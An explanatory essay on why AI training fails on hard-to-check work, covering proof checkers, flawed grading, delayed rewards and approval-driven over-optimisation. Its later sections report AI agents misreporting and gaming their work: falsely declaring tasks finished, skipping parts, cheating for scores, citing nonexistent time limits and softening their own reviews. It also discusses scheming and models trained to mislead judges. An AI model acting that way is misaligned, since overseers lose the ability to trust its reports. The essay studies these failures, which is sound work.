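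On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. No person can read that much code, and nobody had understood the proof when KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) appeared two days later. But the Lean and Mathlib communities had already certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

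They used four tests, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days before the release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. The formal statement has to be the right one. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have tailored it to fit the proof.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
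3. The code has to prove that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof has to be valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. One of them took less than half an hour, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

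People use several checkers because a checker is itself a program and can have bugs. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026. Some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being told to. Still, the worry matters for training, because a reward based on a faulty checker would reinforce an exploit as readily as a real proof. Breitner's own checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

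A program can check a proof that is far too long to read, but people still have to read the statement and judge whether it is the one they meant to prove. Xena gives a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone who knows Lean can spot this in two lines, but stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, recently took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

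### When the answer key is wrong

Research calculations in physics are closer to the limit of what people can check. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The problems are designed to have numerical answers that are hard to guess, and the researchers graded each AI system by comparing its answers with the experts'. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for under $3 each on average.

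Chandra and colleagues initially marked several of Astra's other answers wrong. When they took these answers back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the experts had corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

The grading tested whether the model agreed with an expert, although it had looked like verification. Training a model on the original answers would have pushed it away from some correct physics and towards the experts' mistakes. These mistakes were fairly easy to fix, because each disagreement identified a specific calculation that an expert could recheck. Fixing them would have been much harder if each calculation had taken a year, or if only the AI could do it.

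The test also covers only a small part of what physicists do. They construct theories, decide which questions to ask of them, and turn those questions into calculations, so a verifiable answer appears only late in the process. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are weaker at the earlier stages. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and when a problem is too hard, they are not good at switching to an easier related one. The researchers could not quantify these impressions and acknowledge that others may have had different experiences. Physicists agree only loosely on what makes a problem interesting, so it is hard to see what a grading program would compare the agents' choices with.

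### Why a check may be missing

Even after setting aside everything that a program can check, or that an expert can check with a bit of patience, some tasks remain. They have at least one of these problems:

- The result comes too late. Events will show whether a company's ten-year plan was any good, but not while anyone is training the model that wrote it.
- Nobody has agreed on a criterion. Two good physicists can disagree about whether a problem is worth working on, and neither has made a mistake.
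- Human judgement is systematically wrong. Asking more people doesn't help if they all err in the same direction.
- Failure costs too much to learn from. The outcome would be informative, but no responsible person would arrange to observe it.

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as writing code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, but AI can still be trained on some fuzzy tasks. For example, it is difficult to write a rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people can tell, so their labels make a reliable training signal. Bowkis and colleagues put ordinary writing in the same group, so they don't regard AI's success at writing as evidence that it will do well on fuzzy tasks in general.

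Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where people's labels are unreliable. They give an example from 19th-century physics, when physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. If someone could have trained an AI in 1880 on the approval of leading physicists, it would have learned to assume the aether. Polling more physicists would have made the training signal steadier but no more accurate. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. Physicists could correct the mistake because hypotheses in physics are comparatively easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology.

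### Five rounds in a decade

Late results limit learning in a way that more computing power cannot fix. Suppose an AI system advises people on how to run new businesses, and it takes two years to find out whether a business has done well. The developer collects the first results after two years, adjusts the model, and waits two more years to see whether the adjusted model gives better advice. If d is the delay and T is the time available, the number of successive rounds of learning is at most

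$$R = \left\lfloor \frac{T}{d} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{10}{2} \right\rfloor = 5$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The fifth set of results arrives just as the decade ends, so it can only improve advice given afterwards.

The developer could advise a million businesses at once, which would make each round much more informative by helping to separate good strategies from lucky ones. But all the advice in the first round would come from a model that has not learned from any results. After the model is adjusted, it will make new mistakes, and these stay hidden until two years after it gives new advice. Starting a new batch of businesses every month doesn't shorten this delay. Results would arrive monthly, but each would reflect a model from two years earlier, so a chain of lessons that each build on the last still couldn't be longer than five.

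AlphaGo Zero, by comparison, went through 700,000 updates in about three days, training on new games played by improving versions of itself. Five rounds may be enough to correct a few large errors in a model that already gives good advice, but they are very few for learning a skill.

Delay also makes results harder to interpret. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), a paper on AI agents that run simulated businesses, traces the problem of assigning credit over weeks of delayed feedback to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work. An agent's decisions affect what it later sees. For example, if a store's buyer lets the shelves run empty, the sales log won't include the customers who left without buying anything, which hides part of the evidence that the decision was bad.

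In current AI training, "long-horizon" refers to much shorter tasks. *Tev* (2026), by researchers at Adobe and the University of California, Los Angeles, uses the term for work lasting from hours to days, and says that even these tasks are difficult to verify and have sparse rewards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about business strategies in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). A developer could in principle train on whether a strategy made money, but that could take a long time and there may be few examples to learn from. Developers can also train on earlier signs of success, but these are useful only to the extent that they predict the final result.

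AI may still be able to do long projects well. The engineers who put people on the Moon had no earlier Moon landings to practise on, but they had tested engines, computers and spacecraft, and they applied what they had learned. The limit applies to learning from final results, so it supports premise 2 but doesn't settle whether skill from other tasks can make up for it.

### Whether the next AI system is safe

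The main example in Bowkis and colleagues has nearly all of these problems. They imagine a developer that uses each generation of AI agents to do the research needed to make the next generation safe. Before deploying a new agent, the developer needs an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the agent is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

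The most direct check, putting an agent in a position to do serious harm and seeing whether it does any, is unsafe with a sufficiently capable system. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and probes that read a model's internal state. Running an honesty test may be a fairly well-defined task, but deciding what the result implies about a more capable agent in untested situations is poorly defined and hard to supervise.

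Someone then has to combine the results, which can go wrong even if every result is correct. Suppose the developer starts with even odds that a new agent is scheming, and ten papers each report a finding that is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the findings are independent, the odds that the agent is safe become 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten papers depend on one shared assumption, so that together they amount to a single finding, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the probability of scheming is 33%. Two people could therefore read the same ten sound papers and reach probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 300, depending on whether they treat the findings as independent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to overlap in this way more than human research does, because the agents that produce it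 share training data and even internal parameters. Some of the overlaps would be hard to identify.

Deploying the agent would not quickly reveal whether the estimate was right. If the true risk were 1% for each new agent, a developer would get through ten deployments without a disaster about 90% of the time. At 5%, it would do so about 60% of the time. Ten deployments without a disaster would therefore barely help distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk. They would be even weaker evidence if a scheming agent could behave well for years before acting on its real objective.

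Carlsmith is more optimistic about safety research as a whole and distinguishes three ways of evaluating research. In "number go up" work, researchers check whether a precise measurement improved. In "normal science", they look at experiments, predictions and mathematics, and Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging these. In "conceptual" work, such as philosophy or futurism, people mostly have to judge ideas by thinking them through, and their record is much weaker. Carlsmith considers a lot of alignment research to be normal science. If AI can safely do that part, it could help researchers find better ways to evaluate the conceptual part.

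This is compatible with premise 2, which requires only that some important tasks cannot be checked. But it means that "alignment research" is too broad a category to call uncheckable, and that much of the difficulty lies in the overall verdict.

### Waiting for something to fail

People can verify most kinds of work by waiting to see what fails, so they don't need a clever way to judge quality in advance. If a restaurant hires a bad cook, customers stop coming. If a program only appears to work, people find out once they rely on it. This kind of verification is slow and sometimes expensive.

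A developer could train an AI system by having it run a small company for a year and giving the reward only after accountants and lawyers had spent another year looking for fraud. The developer would not need to know anything about business strategy, but the two-year wait would limit the number of training rounds.

The method depends on failures that people notice and can recover from. Bowkis and colleagues say science works this way in most fields, where later research or the behaviour of real systems exposes mistakes that a single experiment missed. Recoverable failures can include bridge collapses and air crashes that kill people. Engineers could learn from these because other bridges and aircraft remained and there was time to improve them.

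Developers may not get a chance to correct an overconfident safety assessment. Carlsmith compares it with a mistake in research on making AI more capable, where a training run fails and the researchers try again. If the mistake is in a safety case that was supposed to prevent a catastrophe, the failure would show that the assessment was wrong, but a sufficiently capable system working against its developers might be able to stop them from correcting it.

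Much depends on whether the first serious failure would be irreversible, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the risk is contested. They also say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' written reasoning reveals their intentions or their behavior is obviously deceptive. So waiting for failures works to some extent now. If failures become more serious only gradually, developers can keep learning from the smaller ones, and assessing safety will be more like other work with slow, noisy results. But if dangerous failures appear only once systems can conceal them, developers could learn a great deal from the small ones and still be unprepared.

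### Five tasks compared

Most real tasks can be checked only in part, so the table gives the best available check for each task and what that check does not cover.

| Task | Best available check | What it leaves out | Verified training stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker, often within minutes | Whether the statement is the intended one | Yes |
| Large software change | Automated tests, then ordinary use | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Yes, for most of the work |
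| Ten-year drug programme | Clinical trials in patients | Nothing essential, but the verdict comes very late | Only for individual steps |
| National economic strategy | Economic results years later | What would have happened otherwise, and which results matter most | Hardly any |
| Safety assessment of the next AI system | Tests that stand in for the real outcome | The real outcome | Not for the overall verdict |

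Leike uses a large codebase as an example of work that people cannot reliably evaluate, since it may contain many subtle bugs. Code is still among the easier of these tasks to check, because a developer can run it thousands of times in a day. If a fault turns up a month later, engineers can usually undo the change. Security holes are an exception, because an attacker may find one before the engineers do.

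The randomised trial is an excellent check on the drug programme, but with a ten-year delay the formula allows only one round of learning per decade. A laboratory can find out within days or weeks whether a compound binds to its target or poisons cells, but that is only indirect evidence that the compound will help patients. Even if the trial comes too late to train whoever chose the compound, it can keep an ineffective drug from reaching the public. A safety assessment has no comparable later check, because it is supposed to be the last test before deployment.

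Even after waiting to see the results, people may not be able to tell whether an economic strategy was good. If a country's economy grows quickly after a reform, the cause may have been the reform or a rise in the price of its exports, and economists often can't run a controlled experiment to find out. People also disagree about how much growth is worth if it comes with more inequality. Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good.

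Premise 2 therefore holds in a narrower form: some tasks that people want from advanced AI include an essential judgement that no check can assess reliably, quickly, often and safely enough for training. Examples include economic strategy, overall safety assessments and choosing which drug to spend ten years on. Most formal mathematics is not in this group, even when it is far beyond what people can do or read.

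Human professionals usually have no stage of training in which these judgements are checked either. An AI system that advises on economic strategy is more comparable to the political experts Tetlock studied than to surgeons. That comparison is much less reassuring, because Tetlock found that the experts' long-term forecasts were poor.

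## Why approval misleads most where checking is absent

A developer who wants to train a model to choose ten-year drug programmes, and can't wait for the trials, has to score its proposals by what somebody thinks of them. Premise 4 is that such opinions are least reliable on tasks like this one, and that training exploits their errors. To see how this could happen, let V be the true quality of a piece of work and A the approval it gets. Then

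$$A = V + E$$

where E is the judge's error, which is positive when the work seems better than it is. The equation assumes nothing, since E is simply whatever separates approval from quality. What matters is how large E gets and what it depends on.

### Where the error comes from

People give feedback on what they believe an AI system did, which may differ from what it did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turn this into a formula. A piece of work has features, such as being correct or being clearly written, and its value is the sum of those features, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about it. The evaluator adds up the same features with the same weights, but has to use believed amounts in place of actual ones. The error is therefore

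$$E = \sum_i w_i\,(\text{believed}_i - \text{actual}_i)$$

where wᵢ is the weight on feature i. Suppose a client gives a legal memo up to 4 points for getting the law right and 1 point for clarity. A clear memo that gets the law wrong deserves 1 point. A client who is 90% convinced by it gives 4.6, so E is 3.6. If the client looks up the cases and finds the mistake, the memo gets 1 point and the error disappears.

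Lang and Forré identify two ways these beliefs can go wrong. The evaluator may see only part of the work, or may see all of it without being competent to judge it, as when a non-mathematician reads a proof. Both problems tend to get worse as work gets longer and harder. When readers can't tell whether a memo is right, they have to base their belief on something else, perhaps its confident tone or its agreement with what they already thought. Those things then account for most of the difference in approval between two memos.

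Automated checkers show the same pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the programs and AI judges that score models during training. One checker without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. People may do better than this checker, but they face the same difficulty.

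### Errors that only add noise

A large error isn't always harmful to training. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and a judge keeps the one with the highest approval. Let true quality follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let E follow another bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s, unrelated to quality. Approval then has a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, and a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of the winner's lead in approval is real. Multiplying these together gives the winner's expected true quality:

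$$\bar V_{\text{best}} \approx \frac{3.24}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

With a fairly good judge (s = 0.5), the winner is worth about 2.9, and 80% of the apparent gain is real. With a poor judge (s = 3), the winner looks like a 10 but is worth about 1.0, so 10% of the apparent gain is real. A perfect judge would do as well as the poor one by choosing from four answers.

A score of 1.0 is still better than 0, and the poor judge would reach about 1.5 by choosing from a million answers. Random error of this kind wastes most of the effort, but it doesn't make the work worse.

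Reinforcement learning behaves similarly in theory. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, consider a judge who simply accepts or rejects each answer. Let J be the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If p is the proportion of the model's answers that are wrong, training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

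where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything apart from J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise affects only how long this takes. At zero nothing is learned, and below zero wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted scores.

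Models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the scores on 40% of questions, and the model still improved from 4.8% to 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when no scores were reversed. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict.

The judge also has to be better than chance, which isn't guaranteed on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. If the physicists of 1880 would have accepted 90% of papers that assumed the aether and 20% of those that rejected it, J would have been 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. Rad and colleagues expect something similar in programming, where tests get less thorough as problems get harder. In the extreme, programs that pass the tests could be no more likely to work than programs that fail them, or even less likely.

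### Errors that training can find

A judge who is right nearly all the time can still be a bad source of training scores if some feature of an answer reliably fools them. RLHF usually tries to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write this objective as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

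where π is the trained model, π₀ is the starting model, and D_KL measures how far apart their output probabilities are. If training fully succeeds, it multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(b × reward), with b = 1/β, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger b means a weaker penalty and therefore harder optimisation.

Now suppose that one output in 1,000 is persuasive but wrong, and that it earns one more unit of approval than the others, which all earn the same. Its share after training is

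$$\frac{0.001\,e^{b}}{0.999 + 0.001\,e^{b}}$$

This is about 2% at b = 3, 52% at b = 7 and 96% at b = 10. If the other 999 outputs are right, the model goes from almost always right to almost always wrong as b increases, while its average approval keeps rising. The random error in the earlier example could not produce this result.

Making the persuasive output a thousand times rarer, from one in 1,000 to one in a million, only doubles the optimisation needed for it to reach half of all outputs. The required b rises from about 6.9 to about 13.8.

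On hard tasks, right answers may also be rarer than persuasive wrong ones. Suppose one output in 10,000 is right and earns the same extra unit as a persuasive wrong one, while the rest are mediocre. At b = 10, training raises the share of right answers from 0.01% to about 9%, but persuasive wrong answers make up 87%. Training multiplies both shares by the same factor, so persuasive wrong answers remain ten times as common as right ones. A check would have separated the two, because only the right answers would have passed.

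Nobody has to reward persuasiveness for it to spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For any trait that one can score from the output alone, the change in its average level after a training step is

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where s is an output's trait score and ω is the factor by which training changed that output's probability. The trait becomes more common if outputs that have it also tend to gain probability, whatever the reason.

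They tested this by training a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. So the model could learn a bad habit even when the reward properly checked its answers. But it lost reward whenever it followed a wrong hint in training. If a judge who believed the hints had scored the answers, following a wrong one would have earned full reward.

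### Why the remaining errors are the hard ones to spot

Reviewing work changes the mix of errors left in it. Suppose a model's draft contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. That leaves about 4.5 obvious and 9 subtle errors. If the model learns from this review and its second draft contains only as many errors of each kind as reviewers missed, a second review leaves about 0.2 obvious and 8 subtle errors. The work has improved from 100 errors to about 8, but reviewers caught 87% of the errors in the first draft and would catch only about 12% of those in a third.

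Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to optimisation pressure. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to make approval more likely. Human researchers also want reviewers to approve of their work, but their brains aren't adjusted after every review to make that happen. Penalising the errors that reviewers find doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that penalties for detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor can't detect.

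Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI errors to be hard to find. Some of these errors are ones a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but may never think to look at file names. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could detect a test from signs that no reviewer would check.

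AI research may also come to rely on arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rules of thumb drawn from enormous amounts of data. A reviewer could still approve or reject such an argument, but would have to base the verdict on something else.

Finally, copies of a model share their errors, and so do models trained against the same reward model, so adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. The poor judge with s = 3 chose an answer of quality 1.0 from 1,000 answers. Averaging nine such judges with independent errors would cut s to 1 and raise the quality of the chosen answer to about 2.3. But according to a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading AI models acting as judges provided only about as much independent information as two judges would, and averaging two judges raises the quality to only about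 1.4. Human reviewers share biases as well.

Only optimisation pressure comes from training on approval. A model trained entirely on checks could still make strange mistakes, produce unreadable arguments and share its errors with its copies. These problems matter less where a check exists, because the check doesn't require anyone to notice or understand anything. A proof checker can reject an invalid step in a proof that nobody can read. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) therefore limited their AI researchers to problems with public benchmarks, so that a fallible person did not have to decide whether a fix worked.

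Bowkis and colleagues base these reasons mostly on how training works and have not measured how much each one contributes. They also say that many errors in current AI research are still relatively easy to catch.

### How strongly clients select

Defenders of the professional comparison can point out that approval shapes professionals too, yet surgeons haven't learned to charm patients instead of treating them well. This is partly because patients exert very little pressure. A surgeon who sees 250 patients a year for 30 years gets at most 7,500 reactions, most of them vague. The arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues was tiny by current standards, but each run scored 12,800 attempts (100 × 16 × 8), enough to move the model from mostly ignoring wrong hints to nearly always following them.

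How the scores are collected probably matters more than how many there are. In that experiment the model answered each question eight times, and the algorithm compared the eight scores. Because the question stayed the same, any difference in score had to come from the answers. With a human judge, this is in effect a controlled experiment on what the judge likes. A surgeon can't explain the same operation to the same patient in eight ways and compare the reactions. If a patient seems unhappy, the cause may be a poor explanation, or it may be pain.

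The algorithm also acts on every score, whereas a professional may not. At the rate Goldberg and colleagues found for therapists, the odds of a patient leaving after one or two sessions would fall by about 30% over 18 years. In the persuasive output example, training at b = 7 multiplies the odds of that output by about 1,100. The value of b is hypothetical and the two sets of odds measure different things, but a more careful comparison would be unlikely to close such a large gap.

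A model also trains on many kinds of task at once. Knowing tax law helps only with tax questions, but sounding authoritative may help with every task, so every task can reinforce it. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of a similar effect, in which reasoning about how to get reward comes to dominate if the training is diverse enough, even if such reasoning is very rare at the start.

The surgeons' record is poor evidence about training on approval, because developers use approval to change the model and apply it strongly enough to do so.

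### Whether correlation is enough

When errors are random, approval doesn't need to be accurate as long as it correlates with quality. The poor judge's approval had a correlation of only 0.32 with quality, but choosing by it still helped.

Choosing answers by approval can fail even when approval correlates much more strongly with quality, if the errors are of a different kind. Suppose a judge rates 999 in 1,000 answers exactly right, and quality follows the same bell curve as before. The remaining answer has a true quality of −2, but the judge rates it 8. Across all answers, approval and quality correlate at 0.95. The table shows what happens when this judge picks the answer with the highest rating from increasingly large batches.

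| Answers to choose from | Winner's average approval | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | −2.0 |

The judge is a good guide when choosing among up to 100 answers. At 1,000, the batch contains a misleading answer 63% of the time, and the top-scoring answer is on average slightly worse than one chosen at random. At 10,000, the misleading answer almost always wins. Pushing a score past the point where a higher score still means better work is called *over-optimisation*. It happens because the correlation between score and quality describes typical answers, while strong optimisation selects extreme ones.

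So correlation is enough when optimisation is weak, and it can be enough under strong optimisation if errors are independent of quality and very large errors are rare enough. Errors are "light-tailed" if extreme values become rare very quickly, as in a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If extreme errors are more common than that, approval can rise without limit while quality stays where it started. Scores from the two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, which is encouraging, but they also say that independence seems to fail in practice.

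It also helps if there is no easy way to persuade the judge. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, planted loopholes in the scoring of arithmetic problems. A loophole that rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. One that rewarded the opening "Certainly" stopped progress at 64.3%. A loophole that worked only half the time did not do this damage, because the model gained too little from using it. The harm depended on how much reward a trick gained multiplied by how often the model already used it, so a trick that never appears in the model's outputs can't be reinforced.

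Everyday writing often meets these conditions, since readers can tell whether an email says what they wanted. Economic strategies and safety assessments probably don't meet them, because experts share assumptions about such work and their errors are therefore unlikely to be independent. Writing a convincing assessment may also be much easier than writing a correct one. The developer can still keep optimisation weak, but this limits how much the model can improve. It is also hard to know when to stop, because approval rises with each row of the table and, without a check, the developer can see only the approval column.

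## How current AI systems behave on work that is hard to check

A developer who can see only approval can't tell whether training has gone wrong. Researchers can find out by choosing tasks with known answers and keeping those answers out of the training signal. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this with two small language models, and approval and quality diverged much as expected from the arithmetic of approval and error.

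### Higher approval without better answers

One model answered reading comprehension questions. For each, it read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a bit under 4,000 words), chose between two answers, and argued for its choice. The other model wrote programs to solve difficult algorithm problems. People working without a time limit had already settled the answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

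Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice by ordinary RLHF, first with a reward model based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers, then with one based on judgements of this kind of argument. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded each program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because programmers in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by running two or three simple tests. It correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63).

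35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
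| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the second, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazier.

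The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but some of the earlier evidence was nonsense. After training, the made-up evidence was more convincing and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programs became harder to read, which led judges to rely on their own simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

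When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The training signal therefore caused the difference, which directly supports premise 4.

The judges had little time, though. Most people need about 15 minutes to read 4,000 words, and a judge with several hours might have caught many of the errors. Wen and colleagues reply that much of the feedback companies use comes from people who spend about a minute on it. The experiment also uses lack of time as a proxy for lack of competence, and the two may have different effects. More time would help someone check a claim against a passage, but it might not help them much in judging an economic strategy.

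### One user's experience with large tasks

Those models had seven billion parameters each and were far weaker than the ones people use now. The evidence about stronger models on bigger tasks is much less controlled. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April through the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often as agents that worked for long periods without supervision. Greenblatt found that they oversold their work, skipped parts of it and reported that they had finished when they clearly hadn't. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks and on work that a program can't easily check.

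In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, and it added no way to interrupt the program. The existing tests passed because nothing they covered had changed. In its report, the model said the old versions were there for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it answered that it had not.

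Cheating was a separate problem, and he saw more of it with Opus 4.6. On one task, several agents tried different ways of raising a score, and another agent then described and merged their approaches. One approach got its score through blatant cheating. The merging agent's summary didn't flag this, though the agent acknowledged it as soon as he asked. By then he had already wasted time on combining the approaches. On some kinds of very hard task with no clean automatic grading, he saw cheating well over half the time.

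He found the early stopping hard to fix. He gave the agent a checklist to complete before it could stop, but it skipped steps or cited time limits that didn't exist. He then required it to declare that it had thoroughly finished, and it sometimes did so falsely. His final setup mostly worked, but it was slower and produced a lot of bloat.

### Reviewers that believed the write-ups

Greenblatt found that having another AI review the work helped. In fairly simple cases, a reviewer told to distrust existing write-ups usually gave a reasonable picture of the work. In harder cases, the write-ups often misled reviewers. Some led reviewers to believe that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact type of cheating. Agents that requested reviews of their own work sometimes worded the request in a way that made the review less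 critical.

Reviewers' ratings could therefore be a poor guide to progress, partly because the runs in which the AI cheated accomplished less but looked better to reviewers. Anyone who chose among runs by rating would tend to pick those runs.

Greenblatt also noticed that reviewers judged a project less accurately if its agents had already been using regular reviews to decide what to work on. He suspects that work shaped to satisfy one reviewer also tends to satisfy a slightly different one. If so, a reviewer's approval can become a less reliable sign of good work even if nobody retrains a model on it. An agent that revises until a reviewer stops objecting applies some of the same pressure as training.

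He tailored prompts and checks to specific problems, and they resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. But he had to work out for himself what to look for, and he thinks a general-purpose version would have done worse.

### Bad grading or lack of ability

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check work during reinforcement learning. The parts that Opus skipped tended to be tricky ones, where a failed attempt would be visible but an omission might not be. Suppose an attempt at such a part fails half the time, success earns 1 point, a visible failure loses 4, and the grader never notices omissions. Attempting the part then scores −1.5 on average and omitting it scores 0, so training favours omitting it. If the grader noticed every omission and deducted 4 points for it, attempting the part would score higher on average.

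This is a guess, since he could not observe the training, and he offers other possibilities. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Training may have penalised long attempts or cut them off, which could have taught the model to stop early even on tasks that can be checked perfectly.

Some of the trouble was probably due to limited ability. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to its context being five times as large. Limited ability explains unfinished work better than it explains a report that the work is finished, especially when the model corrects the report as soon as someone asks. But these corrections are also ambiguous evidence. When Greenblatt asked for a review of possible issues, a model sometimes took the request as a hint that there was one, and once it kept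 asking where the issue was when there wasn't any. A model that reports a problem when questioned may have already detected it, or may have checked properly only after being asked.

Greenblatt thinks the behaviour comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, combined with something like motivated reasoning. He does not infer deliberate sabotage, and he hadn't seen Anthropic's models tell a clear and obviously intentional lie, though the false declarations come close. He also says his workload is unusual and that people who work closely with a model on ordinary software probably see much less of this. The account is one person's experience, without a comparison group or systematic counts.

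Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, these behaviours would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to getting useful work done. He gave a 45% chance that they would almost disappear by then. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for the models of that time as his tasks were for Opus. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on the work that is hardest to check, where experts often disagree and tests are of little use. A developer could therefore see a big improvement on most tasks and still have the problem on safety assessments.

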